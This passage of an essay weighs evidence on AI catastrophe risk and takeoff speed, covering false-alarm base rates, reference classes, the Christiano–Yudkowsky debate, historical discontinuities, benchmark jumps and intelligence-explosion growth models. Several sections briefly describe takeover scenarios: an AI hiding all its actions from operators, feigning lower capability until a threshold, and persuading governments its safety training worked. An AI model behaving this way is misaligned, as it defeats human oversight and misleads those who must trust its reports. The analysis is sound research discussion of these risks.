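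The count gives a reason to distrust casual lists of false alarms. Critics had cited all 88 cases as examples of overreaction, but about a third of the risks turned out to be real.

### How a mostly false alarm can still be evidence

Even if most alarms are false, an alarm isn't necessarily evidence that a technology is safe. In an invented example, 5 of 100 new technologies are gravely harmful and 95 are harmless. People raise an alarm about 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the harmless ones.

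| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely harmful | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| Total | 61.5 | 38.5 | 100 |

Of the 61.5 alarms, 57 are false, so someone who called every alarm false would be right 93% of the time. But the other 4.5 are about technologies that are gravely harmful. That is 7.3% of the technologies people worried about, compared with 5% of all technologies and 1.3% of those nobody worried about. An alarm is therefore a reason to raise the estimated probability that a technology is gravely harmful from 5% to 7.3%.

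The size of the increase depends on how much more often people raise alarms about harmful technologies than harmless ones. In this example, they raise alarms about 90% of harmful technologies and 60% of harmless ones, or one and a half times as often. If they raised alarms about 60% of both, the estimate would stay at 5% after an alarm. The estimate would fall only if harmful technologies attracted fewer alarms than harmless ones. This could happen if the worst harms were slow and hard to see, as with leaded petrol, while the public worried about the technologies teenagers use. If people raised alarms about only 40% of harmful technologies and still 60% of harmless ones, an alarm would lower the estimate to 3.4%.

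Sceptics are right that an alarm means little in a society that worries about nearly everything. But to treat an alarm as reassuring, they would need to show that people systematically worry about the wrong technologies, and nobody has good enough figures to show this in general.

A rule can also be right most of the time without being useful. *Rock is Strong*, a response to an earlier essay by Alexander, retells his story of a security guard in a shop that hardly ever gets robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind. If he stopped checking and assumed it was always the wind, he might be right for his whole career, but his employer would have no reason to pay him. Checking takes a minute and missing a robber could cost the shop a lot, so he should check even if the chance of a robber is tiny.

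Precautions aren't always as easy as looking out of a window. Vaccinating tens of millions of people against swine flu was expensive, and some of them died afterwards. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, though others thought it would then take too long to distribute. How much to do about a probably false alarm depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, how well the precaution would work, and the precaution's expense and risks.

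### Fifty alarms and no extinction

The example above concerned grave harm, but many AI risk estimates concern human extinction, which no technology has caused. If history contained 50 alarms comparable to the one about AI, how low an estimate of extinction risk would that record justify?

Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has happened s times in n trials has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next trial. With no extinctions in 50 alarms, this comes to 1/52, or about 1.9%. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. Statisticians often prefer a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The formula then becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), and the chance is 0.5/51, or about 1%.

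With no extinctions in the record, both answers are cases of one formula, mk/(k + n), where m is the probability you started with and k is the number of past cases that your starting belief is worth. Laplace's rule has m = 50% and k = 2, while the Jeffreys prior has m = 50% and k = 1. Someone who thought from the outset that a new technology had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, and gave that belief the weight of one case, would get much lower figures:

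| Alarms counted | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Prior starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

Fifty safe outcomes can't by themselves push the estimate much below 1%. The person in the last column gets to 0.02% mainly by starting fifty times lower than the others. That lower start may well be reasonable, because Laplace's rule initially treats a 90% chance of extinction as just as plausible as a 1% chance, which makes little sense for a technology like a new loom. A sceptic can fairly argue that people know a lot about how hard it would be to kill every human, and that a sensible prior should reflect this. But then the low estimate depends on that knowledge and on whether it applies to AI, and the history of panics contributes much less than it seemed to.

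The number of cases is just as open to dispute. Most past alarms, such as the one over comic books, were not about extinction, so humanity's survival is not evidence of whether people can recognize a technology that might cause it. Particle colliders are the only case in the earlier table with a clear claim of extinction. Counting that case alone gives an estimate of 25% or 33% under the first two methods, which mostly reflects how little can be learned from one case.

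The record is better at excluding high rates than low ones. If each of the 50 alarms had carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only a 0.5% chance of surviving them all. At 1% each, its chance would have been about 61%, and at 0.1%, about 95%. So a clean record is strong evidence that the typical alarm didn't carry a 10% risk, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. These calculations also assume that the new case resembles the old ones.

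### Which past cases resemble AI

A reference class is the set of past cases with which you compare a new one. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander's 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, shows how much a risk estimate depends on which class you choose. A sceptic might count about a hundred important inventions since the beginning of farming, note that humanity survived them all, and put the base rate of extinction (how often it occurred in the reference class) at about 0%. Alexander countered that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in the human family, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which makes the base rate about 100%.

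Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1/102, or about 1%, based on the hundred safe inventions, and 13/14, or about 93%, based on twelve displacements out of twelve. Giving the inventions nine times as much weight as the species would produce a combined estimate of about 10%. Each additional percentage point of weight on the species comparison would raise that estimate by almost a full point.

Both comparisons are loose, and Alexander used round numbers to make a debating point. The earlier human species didn't design their successors. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of Africa for a very long time, and some ancient populations may have disappeared by evolving or interbreeding rather than by losing a struggle. Outside the human family, more intelligent species often don't displace less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for example, but mice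 are still plentiful. Humans, though, have exterminated many other animals, often without particularly wanting to.

A sceptic can also reply that inventions are the better reference class. There are many of them, historians have documented them well, and companies make and sell AI much as they do other products. Anyone who puts AI in a different class should have to give a reason. The usual reason is that no earlier invention could form plans and pursue them against its makers' wishes. The comparison with other inventions seems better for an AI system that people can easily switch off. It gets weaker as systems become more capable and independent, and neither class fits superintelligence well.

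Doomsday prophecies are a third possible class. Every prophecy that set a date for the end of the world has so far failed when the date came. Sceptics see a resemblance between doomsday groups and people who warn about AI, since both are small groups who believe that the end is near and that they are among the few who understand why. That resemblance is a reason to check the reasoning behind the AI warnings carefully. But most prophets relied on scripture or revelation, so their failures are weak evidence against an argument based on how a machine might behave.

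Users of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years, call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", and regulars there advise against taking part in it. But a forecaster who declines to choose a class still needs a starting estimate. Alexander says that anyone who relies on one base rate has to argue that it is better than the others, and that Cowen hadn't done so. A sceptic who names only inventions, or a pessimist who names only extinct species, has largely determined the estimate by choosing those examples. You can at least show how the estimate changes with the class and then argue about which features of AI matter.

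### Nobody records an extinction

Observer selection can also explain why every doomsday prophecy has failed, since nobody would be here to count one that came true. The same distortion affects the record of any technology that might have killed everyone.

Suppose a thousand inhabited planets each face 50 dangerous inventions. If every invention carries a 1% chance of extinction, about 605 planets will survive. If the chance is 10%, about five will. Historians on every surviving planet will find 50 alarms and no extinction, whether the danger was large or small.

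Some people conclude that humanity's survival is no evidence of how dangerous past technologies were, so you should ignore the 50 safe outcomes and return to your original prior. Others reply that survival still favours the lower rate, because historians exist on 605 planets under that rate and on only five under the higher one. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't wonder about it if they had hit him. Philosophers haven't settled which view is correct.

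Sceptics' more practical answer is to look at disasters that leave survivors. An accident that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so observer selection would hardly hide it, and no new technology has caused an accident on that scale. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a great many people. This is probably the best argument from the historical record for a low estimate of AI risk.

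How much a lack of past disasters tells us about AI risk depends partly on the speed of takeoff. If weaker systems come first and sometimes go badly wrong, the damage will give some indication of what stronger systems could do, and a lack of serious accidents would be reassuring. If the first serious takeover attempt succeeded, there might be no smaller disasters to observe beforehand. Other evidence can sometimes avoid this problem, as the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars did for fears about particle colliders, but nobody has comparable evidence for superintelligence.

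### Alarms without a tested mechanism

Thoughtful sceptics give less weight to an alarm if its supporters can't demonstrate how the harm would occur. The invented example of 100 technologies shows why this is sensible. Suppose people can tell an alarming story about 90% of the harmful technologies and 85% of the harmless ones. Hearing such a story then raises the probability of grave harm only from 5% to 5.3%. Suppose instead that scientists can demonstrate a mechanism for 60% of the harmful technologies and, by mistake, for 5% of the harmless ones. A demonstrated mechanism would then raise the probability from 5% to 39%.

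The historical cases broadly fit this pattern. Engineers could demonstrate the year-2000 fault on a computer, while the fear of strangelets depended on speculative physics. The gene-splicing alarm may be the most useful comparison for a sceptic, because the experts who raised it could describe a plausible mechanism but had no evidence of harm.

Testing doesn't remove all doubt. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't work the same way in people. A test is useful only if it resembles the situation people are worried about. An untested mechanism can also be real. CFC manufacturers called the theory of ozone depletion unproven, but later measurements confirmed it.

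Researchers can test some of the claims behind the alarm about AI. They can check whether a system pursues an aim its makers didn't intend, and whether it hides this from them. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take control of the world, so we would lack that test whether or not the danger is real. Sceptics are right to demand evidence for the claims that researchers can test, but the lack of a test that nobody can safely run is no reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

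### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

One response to this doubt is to stop trying to forecast. Tyler Cowen, whose blog post prompted Alexander's reply about reference classes, argued for this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He observed that nearly all living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change, and he expected AI to end that period. No one in the early days of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what changes would follow, and he thought no one could foresee AI's longer-term effects either.

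Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as fairly unlikely. He distrusted people who had argued themselves into fearing AI. He believed that people who kept arguing would become steadily more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how all its parts might go on working together. He may be right, but he gave no evidence for this, and a complicated society may also be easier to destroy than to maintain.

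Cowen thought the danger deserved attention. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he favoured developing AI, concluding, "We should take the plunge." He argued that refusing to develop it wouldn't preserve the stability Americans were used to, because that stability was ending anyway. He thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks. He also saw no realistic prospect of an international agreement, and preferred American leadership to waiting for China.

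Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The extreme uncertainty would hardly be comforting. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. You could list a hundred such possibilities, with the death of all humans as only one of them, but that wouldn't make its probability 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. Anyone could also make the danger seem smaller by inventing more harmless possibilities.

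He also rejected the idea that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. He recalled that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors told people there was no evidence that the new virus could spread between humans. They said this because nobody had yet done the studies.

Alexander's criticism undermines Cowen's step from "no one can foresee" to "distant possibility". If the future is that unpredictable, nobody can justifiably call extinction a distant possibility. The criticism is weaker against the rest of Cowen's case, which compares going ahead with AI to the alternatives. Someone could put the risk at 10% and still agree with Cowen if they thought a pause would fail or make things worse. Alexander's reply barely addresses that comparison, apart from a joke that modern America is excellent at obstructing new things.

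His own rule, that a statement you know nothing about should get a probability of 50%, doesn't work well either. Suppose you know nothing about whether AI will lead to extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a golden age. Only one of these can be the final outcome, but the rule gives each 50%, for a total of 150%. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, which is the same fault he found in the list of a hundred, so complete ignorance doesn't justify either 50% or 1%.

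Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% at the time, rather than 50%, after a lot of thought about how the technology might develop. Cowen called it a "distant possibility" without giving a figure, and Alexander complained that the phrase could mean 1% or 33%. A government that accepted Cowen's case for going ahead would still need to know which, because a 33% chance of extinction would justify far more expensive precautions than a 1% chance.

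## Whether technology and AI advance in jumps

People with moderate risk estimates usually expect weaker AI systems to arrive early enough for everyone to learn from them. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* makes the best-known argument for this. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and the two then argued about it in an online chat, later published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They disagree partly about how technology develops in general, so historical data can help test their views.

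### Christiano's case for weaker AI first

A worse version of something is usually easier to build, so Christiano expects someone to have a slightly less capable AI before anyone has an incredibly capable one. The earlier system would still be extremely valuable, so people would use it widely, and it would change the world almost as much. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that less powerful AI had already transformed, which Christiano tries to capture with his test of output doublings.

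Christiano also argues from how companies and investors behave. If a simple change would make an AI product ten times better, a company that wants to make money will look for that change and adopt it. Easy improvements shouldn't stay undiscovered for long once many well-funded groups are searching, so progress should come in modest steps. He doesn't think recursive self-improvement is an exception, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

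In Christiano's view, most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He was never certain that AI would fit it too, and gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He later raised this to 40–50%, almost all of it for takeoffs close to the boundary of his test.

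### Precursors that hardly matter

Yudkowsky agreed that you can always find a precursor in hindsight, but denied that it must have had much effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago in 1942, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but none was just a slightly slower version of the *Flyer*. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

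The nuclear pile shows how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Each new layer of graphite and uranium raised k only a little, but one of them took it past 1.

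The physicists weren't surprised, however, because Enrico Fermi's team had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and worked out in advance roughly which layer would make it critical. Someone who judged the pile by its power output would have had no warning. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that a precursor can have almost no practical effect, but it also shows that experts can sometimes predict a jump if they know what to measure. AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent of k.

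One threshold Yudkowsky suggested is the ability of an AI system to hide everything it does from its operators. A system that could hide only 95% would have good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. A system that could hide everything could safely act against them, so what might be a small gain in ability would lead to an enormous change in behaviour. Alexander adds that a system waiting to cross such a threshold might pretend to be less capable than it was, in which case the economy would grow more slowly than the technology allowed.

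Regulation can also keep useful AI from having much effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time if approval and distribution still took months. He thought AI might destroy the world before regulators allowed ordinary people to buy self-driving cars. Such delays would weaken the link between AI's abilities and economic output, but they wouldn't show that the abilities arrive in jumps.

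### The comparison with apes

Yudkowsky based that stronger claim mainly on human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

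Alexander also converts evolutionary time into AI research time. If the 500 million years since complex animals became common correspond to the 66 years or so from the start of AI research to the debate, then the seven million years between the ancestor we share with chimpanzees and modern humans correspond to about 11 months. An AI at chimpanzee level probably couldn't double world output, so going from there to human level in 11 months would be a fast takeoff. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and there is no particular reason to expect AI research to progress in proportion to evolution.

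Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in a forest, where skill at science or technology was of little use, so a few simple changes could later improve those abilities enormously. Alexander compares this to a firm that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies want their systems to be useful from the start, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy improvement.

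This reply persuaded Alexander not to give the comparison much weight, but it didn't satisfy Yudkowsky. He said that Christiano had found a difference between evolution and AI research and then simply assumed that progress in AI would be smooth. Yudkowsky argued that the human case still showed that a small change to a brain could bring competence in a huge range of new fields at once, and that AI researchers might find a similar change before less general systems had spread through the economy.

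Both have a point. Evolution proves that such a change is possible, but it is weak evidence of what engineers will build on the way to it. Language models have since become useful to hundreds of millions of people without being superintelligent, which is the kind of intermediate stage Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had already allowed in 2021 that systems trained on huge amounts of data could be broadly but shallowly competent, and he thought researchers might still discover something deeper.

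### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, develops that possibility into a specific forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better algorithm exists. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, which is simple enough to fit in the genome.

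He thinks that once researchers get such an algorithm to do anything impressive, they will need only 0–30 person-years of work to turn it into superintelligence. He expects that work to take at most two calendar years, and possibly almost no time. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* assumes it would take millions of person-years to do the same. He also expects the algorithm to need so little computing power that a consumer graphics card could train it to human level. If so, a small group could start a fast takeoff, even without recursive self-improvement.

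Byrnes argues that no useful precursor would come before a brain-like AI system. He thinks language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human writing, and that this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching human level, and a little more would take the system far beyond it. Until it reached human level, customers would have no reason to buy it, because language models would do everything better.

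Christiano's obvious answer is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely go overlooked for years, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. These are weak examples because companies weren't spending billions of dollars looking for either. His better example comes from mathematics, where even an elegant proof may take a very long time to find. Mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, despite a million-dollar prize.

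A critic answered him in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. The critic expects researchers to first run an inefficient version of the new algorithm on a huge computer cluster, perhaps in combination with language models. In the critic's view, somebody would use such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Programs also took many years to get from weak to superhuman play in chess and Go. Even with AlphaZero's method, the critic estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

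The critic's version seems more likely if large companies notice the algorithm early, because they already have the computers and would try it before it worked well. Byrnes's version is more plausible if a few academics develop it while everyone else is busy with language models. His figure of 30 person-years is a guess based on his theory of how brains work. He deliberately doesn't argue in the post for his premise that language models will fall short, and anyone who rejects it has much less reason to expect the rest of his scenario.

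### Ten large jumps

Historical data can at least show how often technology of any kind has jumped. The most systematic study of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers collected suggested examples of sudden breakthroughs, chose performance measures for them, and examined 38 trends in about 21 fields.

They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

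Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The reasons in the table come mostly from Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, and some are tentative.

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
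| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Fastest short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Fastest short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 | Range mattered more than accuracy |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Fastest Atlantic crossing | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | New design theory and a valuable site |
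| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and massive spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Fastest transatlantic weapon | About 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The average trend had about one per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress measured. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat 32% as a rough upper limit for similar technologies. Some trends also include long periods with little data, which makes the yearly rate of jumps look low. Most jumps of every size came after 1800.

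Christiano is right that large jumps are unusual, but they do happen, as Yudkowsky says. Neither could calculate the probability of a jump in AI from these figures. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### Why the jumps happened

Several of the ten involved a threshold on some other measure. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft then steadily gained speed and range. By the time they could cross the Atlantic, they were about four times as fast as ships, so years of improvement in speed appeared in the crossing record at once.

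The missile was a similar case, and physics also set a minimum speed. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach several thousand miles an hour to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than every aeroplane. Grace observes that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, much as Fermi could predict when the pile would go critical.

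Record-breaking machines didn't always have much practical value. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than TNT by weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

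This gives Christiano's view some support. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Buyers often care about features only up to a point. If jumps are rarer in what people are really trying to improve, the usefulness of AI should grow more smoothly than most of its separate abilities. But Grace lists this as an open question, because the researchers hadn't tested whether more effort leads to fewer jumps. They had only three measures of overall value, all hard to estimate.

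Other findings support a faster takeoff. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. The count was quick, and Grace says someone should check it, but it suggests that a jump often starts a period of faster progress.

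Growth can also speed up drastically without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record's average growth increased from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. By the study's main method, no single car was as much as ten years ahead of the trend. An AI takeoff could also be fast without a jump.

The apparent size of a jump also depends on how you extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if you expected ships to grow at a constant rate. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if you extend that curve, the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

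The study included only two trends in AI, image recognition and chess, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. This is weak evidence about AI. The image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data, and a system four years ahead of the trend wouldn't have counted as a jump, even though four years is long enough for a whole takeoff.

### World output as a yardstick

AI Impacts tested Christiano's pattern more directly by checking it against world output. It found two apparent failures, both before 3000 BC, and one near failure. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before that. AI Impacts didn't count this as a failure because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

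Farming and industry are the only two changes that clearly moved the world economy to a much faster rate of growth, and farming probably broke the pattern. A sceptic about fast takeoff can say that the pattern has held for five thousand years, but if AI is a third change of that kind, the relevant record is one failure in two cases, which gives little reason for reassurance or alarm.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both AI Impacts studies, objects to measuring takeoff by economic output at all. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and a loss of control might result from different AI abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than human workers in many jobs, and companies have to build new factories and overcome established competitors. But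 a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction to power.

Humans could also lose control without a dramatic seizure of power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a misaligned AI only has to help persuade governments that its safety training worked and that the people asking for more precautions are paranoid. Economic output could keep growing at its usual pace while this happened.

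Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico, and European powers had taken over most of the Americas by 1700, well before industry greatly increased world growth. A critic replied that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.2% for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. The difference in growth also suggests that the countries leading in a technology may give an earlier warning than world output does.

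Output figures can also hide large differences in technology when some things become much cheaper than others. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and keep buying the two in the same relative quantities. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys only about twice as much. Measured output would be nearly the same in both cases, even though the technology would be vastly different.

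Even a takeoff that passes Christiano's test may give little notice, as in the earlier example of AI output tripling every year. That example assumed that AI only replaces human work. If people and AI produce more together than separately, AI will raise output sooner, and the warning will be longer. Christiano expects a good deal of this complementarity. Output is still worth watching, because a four-year doubling would be hard to miss, but normal growth doesn't show that AI is harmless.

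### Why test scores jump when overall progress doesn't

Tests of AI provide more direct evidence, and single tests show very sudden gains. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

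Measures that combine many tests have risen much more steadily. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on one such index, which continues a rise of about 15 points a year (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

These results are compatible, partly because a percentage score can rise slowly and then quickly while the odds of success grow at a constant rate. A score of 0.5% means odds of about 1 to 200. If a model's odds triple every month, its score goes from 0.5% to 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29%, 55% and 79% over six months, with most of the increase in the last three. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come close to this pattern. The odds roughly tripled each month from late March to 24 July, then rose nearly fourfold in the six weeks to 3 September, a slightly slower rate. Three scores from different models can't establish a trend, and tripling every month is very fast, but steady growth could explain the scores without a sudden leap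 in ability.

Tasks with many steps can produce the same effect. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.6% of tasks that need 100 correct steps in a row. At 99% it will complete 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. A steady fall in mistakes can therefore look like a jump from useless to reliable if only finished tasks are counted.

An index that combines many skills smooths out the jumps in each. If a hundred skills each appear overnight, but on different dates spread over five years, their total rises by one or two a month. Grace guessed, without being sure, that narrow trends would jump more than broad ones for much the same reason. Test designers also tend to write new tests that current models fail, so at any time some test is likely to be at the stage where scores rise fastest.

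Her doubt came from cases like the rocket. Rockets improved quickly for years while aircraft still held the records, and when rockets overtook them, the broad record jumped too. Byrnes expects a new algorithm to overtake language models similarly. Nobody could predict this from an index of the best AI systems, because the algorithm would stay far below them until shortly before it passed them.

If an AI system needed to be good at hundreds of things to take over, a smoothly rising index would be fairly reassuring about the chance of a surprise. But the danger could jump while the index rose smoothly if the system mainly needed to improve at one critical skill, such as hiding its actions.

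### What the investment boom implies

Investors have put enormous sums into AI before anyone has built a superintelligence. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year. Much of that money is for data centres.

The AI boom fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected useful AI to attract investment long before the most powerful systems arrived, while Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before then. The boom is only moderately strong evidence, because one could also happen before a sudden breakthrough. If such a boom was twice as likely under gradual takeoff as under fast takeoff, someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put gradual takeoff at 67%. Someone who had been 90% sure of fast takeoff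 should still be 82% sure.

The boom also makes jumps from sudden increases in spending less likely. Several past jumps followed such an increase, most obviously the Manhattan Project. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a company seeing an exciting result and committing $100 million to it. The four companies plan to spend more than 7,000 times that amount in 2026. Spending cannot grow by that factor again, because the total would exceed world output, but one laboratory could still move a large share of its computers to a promising new method.

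Supporters of fast takeoff can reply that investment isn't output. Even $725 billion is less than 1% of the world economy, and Christiano's test requires the whole economy to double. He thinks takeoff would very likely pass the test if revenue from advanced AI first reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, but he is much less sure it would if revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions.

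The data centres could also make a late breakthrough more dangerous. If somebody discovers an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes expects, the computers to run it will already exist. He thinks there could be enough chips for hundreds of millions of AI systems working at human level and speed. Spending on data centres makes a gradual start more likely, but it would leave people less time to respond to such a breakthrough.

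## Models of AI that improves AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Forethought, a research group that studies how society could prepare for very capable AI, quotes the passage at the start of its analysis in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

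Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first machine is 10% better than its predecessor, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than that original predecessor. If every machine is 10% better than the last, there is no limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even AI able to do all AI research might not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

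### The growth equation

The usual way to study this is to adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to train AI of a given ability halves. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than it did originally. That is a doubling about every nine months. The equation is:

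growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

The important number is the ratio r = λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. For each doubling of A to take no longer than the one before, it needs 1.8 times as much effort as the previous one if r is 1.2, twice as much if r is 1, and 2.4 times as much if r is 0.8.

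While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy equipment. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. The next doubling of A then comes sooner if r is above 1, because it needs less than twice the effort of the last, and later if r is below 1, because it needs more.

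In this version of the model, AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. Forethought calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the extra copies have to be useful, and Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that the gains from running AI agents in parallel diminish very quickly, which would mean a low λ.

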